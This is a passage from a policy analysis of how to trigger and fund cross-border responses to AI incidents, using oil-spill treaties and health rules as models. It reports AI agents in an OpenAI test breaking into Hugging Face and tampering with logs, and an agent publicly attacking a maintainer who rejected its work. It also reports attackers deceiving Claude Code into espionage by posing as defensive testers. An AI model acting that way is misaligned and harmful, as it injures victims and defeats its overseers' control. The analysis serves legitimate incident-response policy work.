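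This identifies the technical source only if the writer was telling the truth, and it doesn't identify the operator. The tracing method that Chocron and colleagues propose would not have been simple to use here either, because an investigator would have had to ask several vendors to search their logs, and a vendor might have records of only the part of the agent's work that passed through its model.

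Shambaugh spent his own time responding, and the harm was to his reputation. He could hardly sue for defamation without knowing whom to sue. Nobody can say whether the incident crossed a border, because Shambaugh is in the United States but the operator could be anywhere. The oil treaties avoid this difficulty because they apply based on where the pollution does its damage.

### The espionage campaign run with Claude Code, 2025

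The third case, number 1263 in the same database, followed a different order. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and spent about ten days investigating its extent. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with the authorities. It disclosed the incident publicly in November. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a small number of them. They had persuaded the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

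Anthropic did not have to search for the technical source because the activity was on its own service. Unlike the victims, it could also contain the attack by closing an account, which cut the attackers off from the model at every target at once. It could not remove the attackers from networks they had already entered, so each victim had to do that at its own expense.

The operator was harder to identify. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but it published little technical evidence and did not name the victims. Some security researchers complained that they had nothing to check the claim against. In Lin's terms, Anthropic had judged who was ultimately responsible, but nobody had to pay anything as a result.

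Sometimes an outside firm, rather than the vendor, exposes a campaign. Gambit Security exposed the lone operator's roughly seven-week series of attacks on nine Mexican government bodies. The firm had recovered some of the attacker's own materials, according to *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*.

### How the three differ from an oil slick

| | Hugging Face | Software maintainer | Claude Code espionage |
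|---|---|---|---|
| First to detect it | The victim | The victim | The model's vendor |
| Containment | On the victim's servers by 16 July 2026; at OpenAI from 19 July | Only the operator could stop the agent | Vendor banned accounts over about ten days |
| Technical source | Identified 20 July | Several models, on the operator's word | Known from the start |
| Operator | OpenAI, identified 20 July | Anonymous | Chinese state-sponsored group, in Anthropic's judgement |
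| Legal responsibility | Two lawsuits pending | No named defendant | No finding |
| Who bore the cost of responding | Hugging Face at first, then OpenAI for its own part | The maintainer | Anthropic and the victims |
| Countries | United States; users elsewhere | United States; operator's country unknown | Not published |

Anyone can see a slick at sea, and a state can sample it without asking permission. In the Hugging Face and Claude Code cases, by contrast, private companies held nearly all the evidence and chose when to release it. In Shambaugh's case, the agent's posts were public from the start, but the records that would have identified the operator were private.

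The location of the harm determined whether containment had to wait until the technical source was known. Hugging Face could contain the intrusion before identifying the source because the intruders were on its own machines. For harm elsewhere, somebody had to find the agent and have the power to stop it. In Tobago, the salvors could pump out the barge without ever finding its owner because it was lying on the reef. Responders can't directly reach an agent running on a stranger's computer, so stopping it usually means finding the operator or the model's vendor and getting them to act.

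In all three cases, people knew that an AI agent was involved before they knew whose it was, or at the same time. Hugging Face could say on 16 July that an agent was involved, but it inferred this from the speed and pattern of the activity. That is weaker evidence than a laboratory finding that tar is crude oil, because a person using ordinary scripts can also produce thousands of actions. Shambaugh's evidence was mainly the agent's own description of itself.

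In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, concentrating on cases with a public response on record. They found that identifying a responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended heavily on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how badly.

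The database relies on news coverage, so it probably overstates how often companies respond. A company in the news has more reason to respond. OpenAI, for example, received letters from state attorneys general within weeks. A small business damaged by an agent might identify the company behind the agent just as quickly and still hear nothing.

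## Setting the trigger

Today, the victim of an AI incident gets help if the company behind it chooses to give some, or if the incident attracts enough public attention. A trigger replaces that choice with a rule that releases help or money once someone shows that the facts meet a condition agreed in advance.

When nobody knows who is responsible, the trigger has to depend on facts that responders can still collect, such as what is failing, in which countries, how fast the failure is spreading and what kind of thing is spreading it. Someone other than the responsible party also has to be able to judge whether the trigger has been met. OpenAI did not know for about nine days that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a trigger that relied on OpenAI to raise the alarm would not have been met during that time.

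### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a list of events that always count. Under the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), a government must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza. It has 24 hours after assessing the case to do so, regardless of how the patient caught the disease. For other outbreaks, officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these four questions is yes, they must notify WHO. The list is quick to apply and leaves little to argue about, but it can only contain events that somebody has already thought of, so the regulations also include the four questions.

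The second kind of trigger is a numerical threshold. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious break-in that could cause data losses or passes at least two of a set of thresholds. One threshold is more than 100,000 affected clients, or more than 10% of those using the service. Others are effects in two or more member states, more than two hours' downtime in a critical service, and costs above €100,000. The firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A bank can classify and report an outage without knowing who caused it, because it can count the affected clients and time the outage, but an AI developer usually has no count of the people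 its model has harmed.

A third method leaves the decision to experts. WHO's Director-General declares an international health emergency after hearing from a committee. Such a committee can deal with something new but may be slow. WHO learned of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in March 2014 and declared an emergency in August. In January 2020 the committee on the new coronavirus was split at its first meeting, and WHO declared an emergency a week later. The member states that decide whether the oil treaties cover a spill face a much narrower question, but they still took 84 days to decide on the Tobago spill.

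The last kind of trigger suits harm that never stops entirely, such as fraud or fake sexual images. No single case stands out, so the trigger is a rise above an agreed tolerable level, much as health agencies declare a flu epidemic when cases exceed the seasonal norm. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend this for deepfakes and for psychological harm from chatbots. This trigger needs years of consistent counts, which nobody has for AI. A rise in the AI Incident Database's numbers could come from more press coverage alone. Someone would also have to set the tolerable level publicly, which for deepfakes means stating an acceptable number of victims.

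### Eight criteria, tested on ten incidents

The most developed proposal for AI, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), uses parts of all four. It sets out criteria for deciding when an incident needs more than a national response. It draws on rules for disease, nuclear accidents, aviation, finance and cybersecurity, and arranges eight criteria in a flowchart that ends in escalation, an alert or no action.

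1. AI was a causal factor.
2. The incident is not in an excluded field, such as military use.
3. It is on a short list that calls for escalation at once. The list covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and an AI system that has evaded its developer's control.
4. If it is not on the list, the assessor decides whether to judge it alone or together with related events.
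5. The assessor rates the harm on a five-level scale.
6. If the harm is below the threshold, the assessor asks whether stopping its spread requires action in another country.
7. The assessor also asks whether irreversible harm in one country has consequences in others.
8. A near miss leads to an alert if it exposes a weakness that other developers or countries may share.

The team left the threshold values open so governments with different risk tolerances could use the same chart. An alert can bring more than information, because it also covers cases where a country lacks the skills or resources to investigate and contain an incident, or has no legal means of making a foreign developer act. For a small state whose hospital systems are failing, such an alert may matter more than a formal escalation.

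The team then ran ten incidents from the AI Incident Database through the chart, asking at which step each would have led to action and what evidence was available at the time. It also invented variations to see what would change the result. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. These proportions are weak evidence of how often the chart would be right, because the team chose the incidents to cover a range of types, including awkward ones, and judged them itself. The exercise is more useful for finding steps that people could not apply.

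The three recurring faults it found in existing rules include waiting for confirmed harm and judging each event separately. The developer who first sees the danger is badly placed to confirm harm, and judging events separately misses harm that appears only across many events, such as mass manipulation. Gomez and colleagues would group small incidents that fall within a set period and share a technical source, a type of behaviour or a setting. DORA already has a more limited version of this rule, which requires firms to combine incidents that recur within six months and appear to have the same root cause.

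The third fault is wording that officials cannot test quickly. The EU's AI Act counts breaches of laws "intended to protect fundamental rights" as serious incidents, but a duty officer has no obvious way to tell whether one has occurred. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on measurable substitutes for such wording.

Better wording would not fix everything, because the people who need the facts often don't have them. Developers would have to pool data before anyone could see a pattern across their products. One group of cases, influence operations linked to Russian military intelligence, left no sign in any developer's systems. Intelligence services, investigative journalists and people auditing the media found them.

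None of the eight criteria depends on whether anybody meant to cause harm. This is sensible because intent can't be established before the operator is known, and the first measures are usually the same either way. Hugging Face reported a crime to the police, and the incident turned out to be a badly contained test, but the company had to replace its credentials regardless. Leaving intent out also avoids a dispute that came up in a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts, summarised in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. The experts noted that some definitions cover only accidents and malfunctions, while others include deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed.

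The second criterion is more troublesome. An assessor who applied the exclusion strictly could not get past step two without knowing whether the agent's operator was using it for military purposes. A workable version would presume that an incident is covered until someone shows otherwise.

### What the EU and California require companies to report

Two legal regimes already define AI incidents that companies must report. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system's malfunction or some other incident involving it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

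- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, the provider of a high-risk system has 15 days to report an incident after the provider or the system's user learns of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement across member states. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit, or as safety parts of regulated products.

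The EU AI Act has two features worth copying. A provider must report once a causal link is reasonably likely, and the first report may be incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) also covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly, for example when it misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis.

"Irreversible" is a worse model for a trigger. The draft guidance's examples include the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct and damage to a substation that would take years to repair. Suppose hospital computers fail in three countries and engineers restore them from backups after four days. Patients may have been harmed, but the disruption was reversible, so it does not count under that heading. A good response therefore makes an event less likely to qualify. The European Commission softens this by asking for an initial report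 if nobody can yet tell whether the disruption is reversible.

Little of this applies yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2026 as the formal start of serious-incident reporting, with a grace period. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvijas Banka (Latvia's central bank), the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive fields and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The guidance was due by August 2025, came out as a draft that September, and was still a draft after the July 2026 amendments.

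Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Its deadlines resemble those of Article 73, but it adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. A theft is reportable even if nobody has yet used the stolen model.

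California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- tampering with a model's weights, or access to or theft of them without permission, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
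- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review developers' reports. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first anonymised summary is due from January 2027.

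*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that late amendments made stolen weights and loss of control reportable only if they result in death or bodily injury. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March and another group uses the copy to attack a water company in September, injuring people. In March the developer knows about the theft but doesn't have to report it under this provision. In September it may have no way of connecting the attack to its model. A warning could have helped only in the months between, when the provision didn't require one. Gomez and colleagues found the same fault in the EU's AI Act.

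The July 2026 break-in shows how much both laws leave out. The agents in OpenAI's test were not a high-risk system under Article 73. The first three categories in California's law don't apply either, because no injury was reported and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The fourth is arguable because the agents tampered with logs in a test that measured hacking rather than deception of the developer, but a lawyer could dispute whether this showed a higher catastrophic risk.

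A trigger does not have to require confirmed harm. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a structured argument, before releasing a model, that it does not endanger national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident. If a company had claimed that its model could not help a novice find and exploit software flaws, one convincing counterexample would give the company 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could then coordinate containment. This trigger catches danger much earlier than either law, but it is only as good as the claims the company chose to make. Ortega also limits the proposal to publicly released systems, so it would have missed OpenAI's internal test.

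Some experts at The Future Society's discussion objected to acting this early because they thought precautionary duties were burdensome, speculative and easy for opponents to label "overreach". False alarms can also lead people to ignore later warnings. In 2009, critics accused WHO of exaggerating after it declared a flu pandemic that turned out fairly mild.

All these rules also have two limitations that earlier deadlines would not fix. They place the duty to report on the company whose system is involved, so they work only when that company knows of its involvement. And a report leads to an investigation or an order to the company, but it does not send anyone to help the victim or pay for the work.

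### Showing that some AI system was the cause

Israel's claimants passed a class test by showing that the tar came from some tanker. The equivalent test for AI would require showing that some AI system caused the harm, regardless of who ran it.

Several kinds of evidence could support this:

- Speed and breadth of activity, which Hugging Face went by, are the most common.
- Records of contact with a model are stronger. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LAMEHUG, malware that asked a language model hosted online for its next commands. An investigator who finds such requests in a victim's network traffic has something close to a laboratory result.
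- Instructions, model names or access keys left behind on a compromised machine would also help.
- So might a reaction to planted text. A language model may follow an instruction hidden in a file it reads, while an ordinary script will ignore it. The planted phrases that Chocron and colleagues use to trace an agent's operator could do this more modest job too, without any help from the vendor.
- A vendor's logs settle the matter if the vendor can be found and will look.

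The evidence in an AI incident is still weaker than the tar from an oil spill. Crude oil has a chemical composition that stays in the sample for weeks, and two independent laboratories will get the same answer. A command looks the same whether a person typed it or a model wrote it. Intruders can delete logs, and people can plant fake prompts, whereas few people would fake an oil spill. The experts at The Future Society's discussion observed that investigators often cannot tell which AI system was involved in an incident, even when they know one was.

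Elimination, which served Israel well, is less use too, because plenty of things on the internet can break into a server.

The boundary of the class is also unclear. Whether oil came from a tanker is a yes-or-no question, but AI may be involved in only part of a cyberattack. A criminal may write the malware with an AI's help, choose the targets alone and let an agent negotiate the ransom. The OECD's definition would cover all of this, since it includes harm that AI use leads to indirectly. Most serious hacking will probably soon involve AI somewhere. The test would then no longer separate AI incidents from other cyberattacks, and a fund for AI incidents would end up covering the cost of cyberattacks in general. Victims would also have a strong incentive to look for an AI in their logs so that they qualify.

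One remedy is to require that the AI system made a material difference, for example by carrying out a substantial part of the harmful activity without a person directing each step. Judges and insurers could apply this test given time, but nobody could apply it reliably on the first morning, which is a reason not to use it then. Article 73's "reasonable likelihood" standard is more realistic for the early days.

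### Hostile acts by states

Under the oil treaties, neither the shipowner nor the Fund has to pay for damage caused by war. Natural disasters and sabotage can also excuse the shipowner, but the Fund still pays for the damage. The 1992 Fund Convention exempts the Fund only if it proves that the damage resulted from an act of war, hostilities, civil war or insurrection, or that the oil came from a warship or another state vessel on non-commercial service.

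Whether claimants are paid can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Israel's claimants did not have to show that the tanker, which was never identified, was privately owned. If they had, they would have received nothing, because they could not have proved who owned an unknown ship.

An AI fund would face the problem far more often, since states use AI agents for espionage and sabotage and routinely deny it. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the Claude Code campaign, but others could not check its evidence. The exclusion would seldom apply if a fund had to prove state sponsorship before refusing to pay, and hardly any victims would be paid if they had to disprove it.

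Such arguments can take years in commercial insurance. The drug company Merck lost about $1.4 billion to the NotPetya malware in 2017. Its property insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey court rejected their use of the exclusion in December 2021, an appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

There are still decent arguments for excluding the acts of foreign governments. The companies paying into a fund would object to covering them, and a hostile state could run up large bills for its rivals' industries at little cost to itself. One attack on the scale of NotPetya could empty any fund that companies would agree to pay into.

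The treaties suggest a compromise in which the exclusion would cover open armed conflict and state-run systems, the fund would have to prove that it applied, and it would affect only compensation. Responders would still get money in the first days, when nobody can tell a state's agent from a criminal's or from a runaway test. Separating response funding from compensation also helps diplomatically, because the fund can pay for a response without accusing anyone. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends opening a prearranged technical channel to the other country before any public attribution, so that the two sides can exchange limited evidence and clarify their intentions.

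### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

A trigger can fail badly even when its conditions are neutral and measurable. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Bank set up a fund to get money quickly to poor countries facing an outbreak. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through derivatives. Investors earned high interest, more than 11% a year on the riskier bonds, and stood to lose their money if an outbreak met certain conditions.

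In August 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak that went on to kill nearly 2,300 people. The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing, because they required at least 250 deaths in total and at least 20 in a second country, and only a handful of people died in Uganda. The fund that ran the bonds gave the response about $61 million from a separate pot of donors' money with looser rules.

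WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 and declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. The conditions for a payout included a wait of twelve weeks from the start of the outbreak, deaths in more than one country and continuing growth in cases. The outbreak did not meet them all until 31 March. More than 200,000 people had died by 27 April, when the fund allocated $195.84 million among 64 countries.

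This was a respond-first arrangement in that nobody had to establish who was to blame for the virus. But it relied on a death toll and spread across borders, which show that an outbreak is already out of control. Those measures are a reasonable basis for insuring against a catastrophe but a poor one for paying to prevent it. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second set of bonds.

Rigid triggers attract investors, who will not put up money if payment depends on a committee's later judgment, and a published formula protects both sides from political pressure. These triggers work well for hurricanes because weather stations and satellites measure wind speed within hours, before most of the repair bills exist. AI incidents have no equivalent early measurement. A condition such as "10,000 machines in three countries" would be easy to price, but responders who contained an incident before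 it spread that far would receive nothing.

### Two thresholds

The World Bank's more flexible fund worked better for Ebola than its bonds did, which suggests separating the decision to help from the decision to compensate. A lower threshold would release response money when harm is under way or imminent, there are reasonable grounds to suspect that an AI system is contributing, and the incident has crossed a border or is likely to. A higher threshold would release compensation on proof that an AI system more likely than not caused the loss, provided no exclusion applies.

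Sending help and paying compensation should have different triggers because delaying help does more harm. Suppose that sending a team costs $500,000 and that, if the incident is real, prompt help avoids $5 million of further damage. Sending the team then makes sense whenever the chance that the incident is real exceeds one in ten, because a tenth of $5 million is $500,000. (These figures are invented, but the threshold depends only on their ratio.) Compensation pays for a loss that has already happened, so it doesn't avoid damage worth many times the payment. The ordinary legal standard of "more likely than not" fits it better, because an undeserved payment is money lost.

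The oil system has only one formal threshold for money, though the Fund did send an expert to Tobago before its member states had agreed that the spill was covered.

The main objection is that a low threshold invites abuse. A company that expects free specialists will spend less on its own, and any ordinary hacking victim can claim to suspect an AI. The fund would also pay for some incidents that later turn out to have nothing to do with AI, and asking for that money back would make officials hesitate in the next incident, which the arrangement was meant to end. Having two thresholds also creates a second dispute, since a claimant who got help in the first week will not see why the fund now doubts that AI was involved.

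A cap on each incident would limit these costs, and the fund's rules could state that a decision to help does not affect any later claim. The fund could then write off false alarms as a running cost. With those conditions, the two-threshold design looks better than a single threshold, although nobody has tried it for AI. A single threshold low enough to allow timely help would be too lax for compensation, while one strict enough for compensation would be met too late to stop any harm.

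| Incident | Lower threshold, for response money | Higher threshold, for compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Met within days of detection, if the risk to users abroad counts as crossing a border | Probably met by 20 July, when OpenAI said its agents were probably responsible |
| Software maintainer, February 2026 | Not met: one person harmed, and no known border crossed | AI cause likely but resting on the agent's own posts; no financial loss on record |
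| Claude Code espionage, 2025 | Met in mid-September, but only Anthropic knew | AI cause clear; a fund could refuse only by proving that a state ran the campaign |

The design fits the order of events at Hugging Face well. By 16 July the company had good grounds to suspect an agent but knew nothing about the operator, and response money is meant for costs like its forensic specialists and rebuilt servers. A company of its size may not need the money, though. The other firms whose systems the agents entered are a harder case, because a threshold does not help a victim who does not know there has been an incident.

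The espionage campaign has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Only the vendor, Anthropic, could have set off the trigger, so its warning would have to be sufficient grounds even if the victims had no logs of their own. The victims could then have paid for specialists to clear their networks while Anthropic was still banning accounts.

Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer, would get no money under either threshold. Gomez and colleagues' eighth criterion might justify alerting other developers, because an agent that attacks a person who turned down its work shows a weakness that other agents may share. If hundreds of volunteers began receiving such posts in a month, the baseline trigger would apply, but only if someone had already been counting the posts.

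## Taking charge and getting help across borders

Once a trigger has released people and money, someone still has to decide how to use them, and often has to ask a foreign government or company for help. For accidents at sea, governments settled most of these questions in advance by treaty. In an AI incident, private companies hold most of the means to stop the harm, and governments have agreed on much less about how to reach those companies.

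### What states agree to before a spill

The main treaty is the *International Convention on Oil Pollution Preparedness, Response and Co-operation* (OPRC, 1990), which more than 100 states have joined. Member states must require the masters of their ships to report any actual or probable discharge of oil to the nearest coastal state without delay. Masters must also report any other oil the crew sees at sea, whoever spilled it, and governments ask civil pilots to do the same.

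The AI reporting rules in the EU and California don't require bystanders to report incidents. A cloud company that noticed a stranger's agent attacking its customers would not have to tell anyone under those rules, although it might be the first to know.

A state that receives a report under OPRC must assess the event and then warn every state whose interests are affected or likely to be affected. It must share its assessment and plans with them, and keep them updated until the response ends or the states agree to act jointly. It can do all this without knowing whose ship it was. Bonaire had 19 days between the first report of the Gulfstream off Tobago and the first traces of oil on its shores, which is long enough to prepare if someone passes on the warning.

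Each state must also have a national contingency plan and name a responsible authority, a contact point for reports, and an authority "entitled to act on behalf of the State to request assistance". The last matters because a foreign official who is asked for help needs to know that the caller can commit a government to paying for it.

Under OPRC, states also promise to keep a minimum stock of equipment, hold regular exercises and prepare detailed response plans, but only within their capabilities. The convention has no inspectors and no penalty for a state that fails to maintain its equipment.

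### Who pays foreign helpers

States that have joined OPRC agree to send advice, technical support and equipment when an affected state asks and the spill is serious enough. They only have to help as far as they are able, so a government can decline if its own equipment is in use. States must also make it easy for foreign ships, aircraft, people and cargo involved in the response to enter and leave.

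The OPRC annex has default rules on cost, which apply unless the states have agreed otherwise:

- If a state asked for help, it reimburses the helper. It can cancel the request at any time, but it still owes whatever the helper has already spent or committed.
- If a state acted on its own initiative, it bears its own costs.

The assisting state calculates its bill under its own law and normal practice. Suppose a neighbour sends aircraft and charges $2 million, but the 1992 Fund accepts only $1.4 million of that as reasonable. The requesting state may ask the neighbour to write off the other $600,000 or to wait for payment. The neighbour must give due consideration to the needs of developing countries, but it can refuse.

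The helping state therefore knows from the start who owes it money, even if nobody ever finds the shipowner. But the state asking for help takes on the bill before it knows whether anyone will reimburse it, which gives it a reason to ask late. A state that acts without being asked may still recover its costs, because the annex leaves it free to claim from third parties. The 1992 conventions cover preventive measures wherever a state takes them, so a neighbour protecting its own coast can claim against the shipowner and the Fund.

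### Tiers, commanders and advisers

Spill planners sort responses into three tiers. At Tier 1, a port or oil terminal can handle the spill with its own equipment. At Tier 2 it needs regional or national help, and at Tier 3 it needs international stockpiles and specialists. The oil industry developed the system, and many national plans now use it. The tier depends on how much help the responders need, not on who caused the spill. Tobago, for example, started at Tier 2 and brought in foreign specialists a day later.

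When several organisations respond to the same spill, somebody has to be in charge. The United States has joined OPRC but not the IOPC Funds. The U.S. Code's *Oil and hazardous substance liability* requires the president to direct all federal, state and private removal efforts when a spill substantially threatens public health or welfare. In practice a federal on-scene coordinator does this, and for spills at sea this is usually a Coast Guard officer. The government may skip the normal rules on contracts and hiring, and may destroy the vessel if necessary. The shipowner must follow the national plan or the government's directions, and needs the coordinator's agreement to depart from its own approved response plan.

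Britain had no official with a similar power over salvage when the Torrey Canyon ran aground, but it has had one, known as SOSREP, since 1999. SOSREP can overrule owners and salvors, and ministers are expected to stay out of the decisions.

Most countries see few large spills, so their commanders have little experience with them. They can call in ITOPF, the tanker owners' technical body. According to ITOPF's *About Us*, it has attended more than 850 incidents, and about 20 of its 45 staff are on call at all hours to go to a spill. Britannia P&I's *Membership of ITOPF* (2024) describes its role on site as always advisory, and its help as normally free apart from expenses when the ship's insurer or owner asks for it. Governments and the IOPC Funds can also ask for help, as the Fund did in Tobago.

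ITOPF also analyses claims after a spill, so an official who follows its advice during the clean-up has a fair idea of which costs the payers will later accept as reasonable. This matters a lot to a state that spends its own money first. But ITOPF's main clients are shipowners and their insurers, who benefit when a clean-up is cheap. Its record and scientific reputation are the main safeguards against bias.

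### The Bonn Agreement

North Sea states signed the Bonn Agreement in 1969, two years after the Torrey Canyon oil spill, and replaced it with a broader version in 1983. It divides the North Sea and nearby waters into zones, each the responsibility of one country or, in some areas, several jointly. The responsible country assesses any slick in its zone, warns the others and keeps watching it until it drifts into the next zone. Members also share patrol flights to look for slicks. Their default rules on cost are the same as those in the OPRC annex. The Mediterranean instead has a joint centre in Malta, REMPEC, which advises governments and helps them find assistance.

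Under the Bonn Agreement, the location of an oil spill determines which state must monitor it, so states avoid arguing over whose ship the oil came from. But an AI agent does not have a single location. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took credentials from servers in four cloud regions while running on OpenAI's systems. A workable substitute would make the first state to receive a credible report responsible for assessing it and warning others until another state agrees to take over.

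### Acting against somebody else's ship

The Intervention Convention, or *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969), sets out when a coastal state may intervene as Britain did with the Torrey Canyon. After a maritime casualty, a state may take measures on the high seas to prevent "grave and imminent danger" to its coast from oil pollution, if it can reasonably expect major harm. It may not act against warships or other government ships on non-commercial service.

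Before acting, the state has to consult other affected states, especially the one whose flag the ship flies. It also has to notify people whose interests the measures would affect, but only those it knows of or learns about during the consultations, so an unidentified owner can't delay the response. In extreme urgency, the state may act without consulting or notifying anyone first.

The limits are applied after the state has acted. Its measures must be proportionate, which depends on how large and likely the damage would be without them, how likely they are to work, and how much damage they would cause. A state that does more than was reasonably necessary must pay for the excess damage, and either side can take a dispute to conciliation and then arbitration. By these standards, it would have been hard to criticise the 1967 bombing for damaging the ship, which was already lost, but easier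 to question its chances of working.

The convention is seriously limited as a model for AI because it applies on the high seas, where no state is sovereign, and gives no right to enter another country's territorial waters. Data centres are always in a country's territory or aboard someone's ship.

### Protecting and paying the responders

Responders can make an emergency worse, and a salvage firm that expects lawsuits may stay away. The U.S. Code exempts responders from liability for clean-up costs and damages that result from their help or advice, if they followed the national plan or the government's directions. The responsible party pays those costs and damages instead. The exemption doesn't cover the responsible party, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, or claims for injury or death.

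According to MarineLink, there is no recorded case of a court finding a responder liable under this provision. But people have sued responders, alleging injury or gross negligence, and the responders had to pay for lawyers. The industry has asked for broader protection without success, partly because some feared that reopening the law would bring unwelcome changes and others wanted injured people to keep the right to sue.

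For most of the twentieth century, salvors worked under the principle of "no cure, no pay", earning a share of the value they saved. According to IMO's *International Convention on Salvage*, a salvor who towed a leaking tanker away from a sensitive coast and then lost it got nothing. Few firms would take on a ship that was likely to sink, though these ships were often the greatest threat to the coast.

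Article 14 of the 1989 Salvage Convention introduced special compensation. A salvor who works on a ship that threatens the environment can recover expenses from the shipowner even if the ship and cargo are lost, plus a bonus if the work reduced the damage. In 1997 Britain's highest court ruled, in a case about the tanker Nagasaki Spirit, that the expenses could not include profit. Working out the expenses was also slow and costly.

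Salvors, shipowners and insurers responded in 1999 with the SCOPIC clause, an optional addition to the standard Lloyd's salvage contract. Tatham, a columnist on salvage, writes that it was meant to let the parties contract out of Article 14 and that most salvors insist on having it. Under Lloyd's *SCOPIC 2018* (2018), the salvor can invoke the clause at any time by written notice, even if there is no threat to the environment. The shipowner then has two working days to provide $3 million in security, as a bank guarantee or a letter from its insurer. Once notice is given, the salvor earns fixed rates for people, tugs and equipment, plus 25%.

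Suppose those rates come to $4 million, which the bonus raises to $5 million. If the ordinary salvage award is only $2 million because little was saved, the shipowner pays the remaining $3 million. If the award is $9 million, the salvor loses a quarter of the amount above $5 million and ends up with $8 million. This discount discourages salvors from invoking the clause when they don't need it.

*The Development of Environmental Salvage* (2018) reports that salvors receive only the minimum, under Article 14 or SCOPIC, in almost 24% of cases. The solicitor Helene Peter-Davies writes that the SCOPIC clause made contractors less reluctant to work on ships that were in extreme danger or worth little. Few contracts now use it directly. The International Salvage Union's *2025 Annual Review* (2026) counts 16 published Lloyd's contracts in 2025, with SCOPIC invoked in seven, but adds that other salvage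 contracts use SCOPIC rates as a benchmark.

SCOPIC depends on a shipowner who responds. Nobody could have demanded $3 million in security from the Gulfstream's missing owner, and the salvors started work only after Trinidad and Tobago had agreed to hire them, fifteen days into the spill. The other legal devices work when the owner is unknown, but SCOPIC needs the state to take the owner's place.

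### Who can contain an AI incident

Containing and cleaning up an AI incident mostly involves changing accounts, software and network connections. A particular company or person controls each one, and usually nobody else can change it without a court order.

| Action | Who can take it | What a foreign authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate infected machines | Their owner, or the cloud company that hosts them | Ask the country's cyber response team to contact the owner |
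| Cancel stolen passwords and keys | The service that issued them | Warn the service, which normally has every reason to act |
| Close the account behind an agent | The vendor of the model, if the agent uses a hosted one | Ask the vendor, directly or through its government |
| Suspend a model | The developer and any company hosting it | In the EU, request withdrawal from the market, with fines for refusal; elsewhere, mostly persuade |
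| Switch off the agent | The operator, or whoever controls the computer it runs on | Ask local police, who usually need a court order |
| Preserve logs | The victim, the vendor and the hosts, each for their own part | Request preservation under a cybercrime treaty |

Wiping and rebuilding a machine removes the intruder but may also destroy the evidence of where it came from, so responders should first copy the machine's memory and logs if the repair can wait that long. Other companies may hold useful logs too, but many delete them on a schedule to save money or protect their customers' privacy. It is worth asking them on the first day to keep those logs, before anyone knows whether they will matter.

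The proportionality test in the Intervention Convention is a good way to choose among these actions. Closing one account harms one customer, and the vendor can reopen it the next day if the suspicion was wrong. Suspending a widely used model could stop thousands of businesses and perhaps some hospitals from working, and it may not stop an agent that can switch to another company's model, as the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh could. A government that demanded a suspension on weak evidence ought to pay for the damage, as a coastal state would have to under the Convention. No company can switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

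### Asking across a border

No treaty gives a state the power to order these actions in another country. A government can still ask, and cyber response teams handle such requests for one another every day. Hundreds of them belong to FIRST, an international association, and know whom to call. Asking works well when the recipient wants to help, for instance when a hosting company learns that its own servers are infected.

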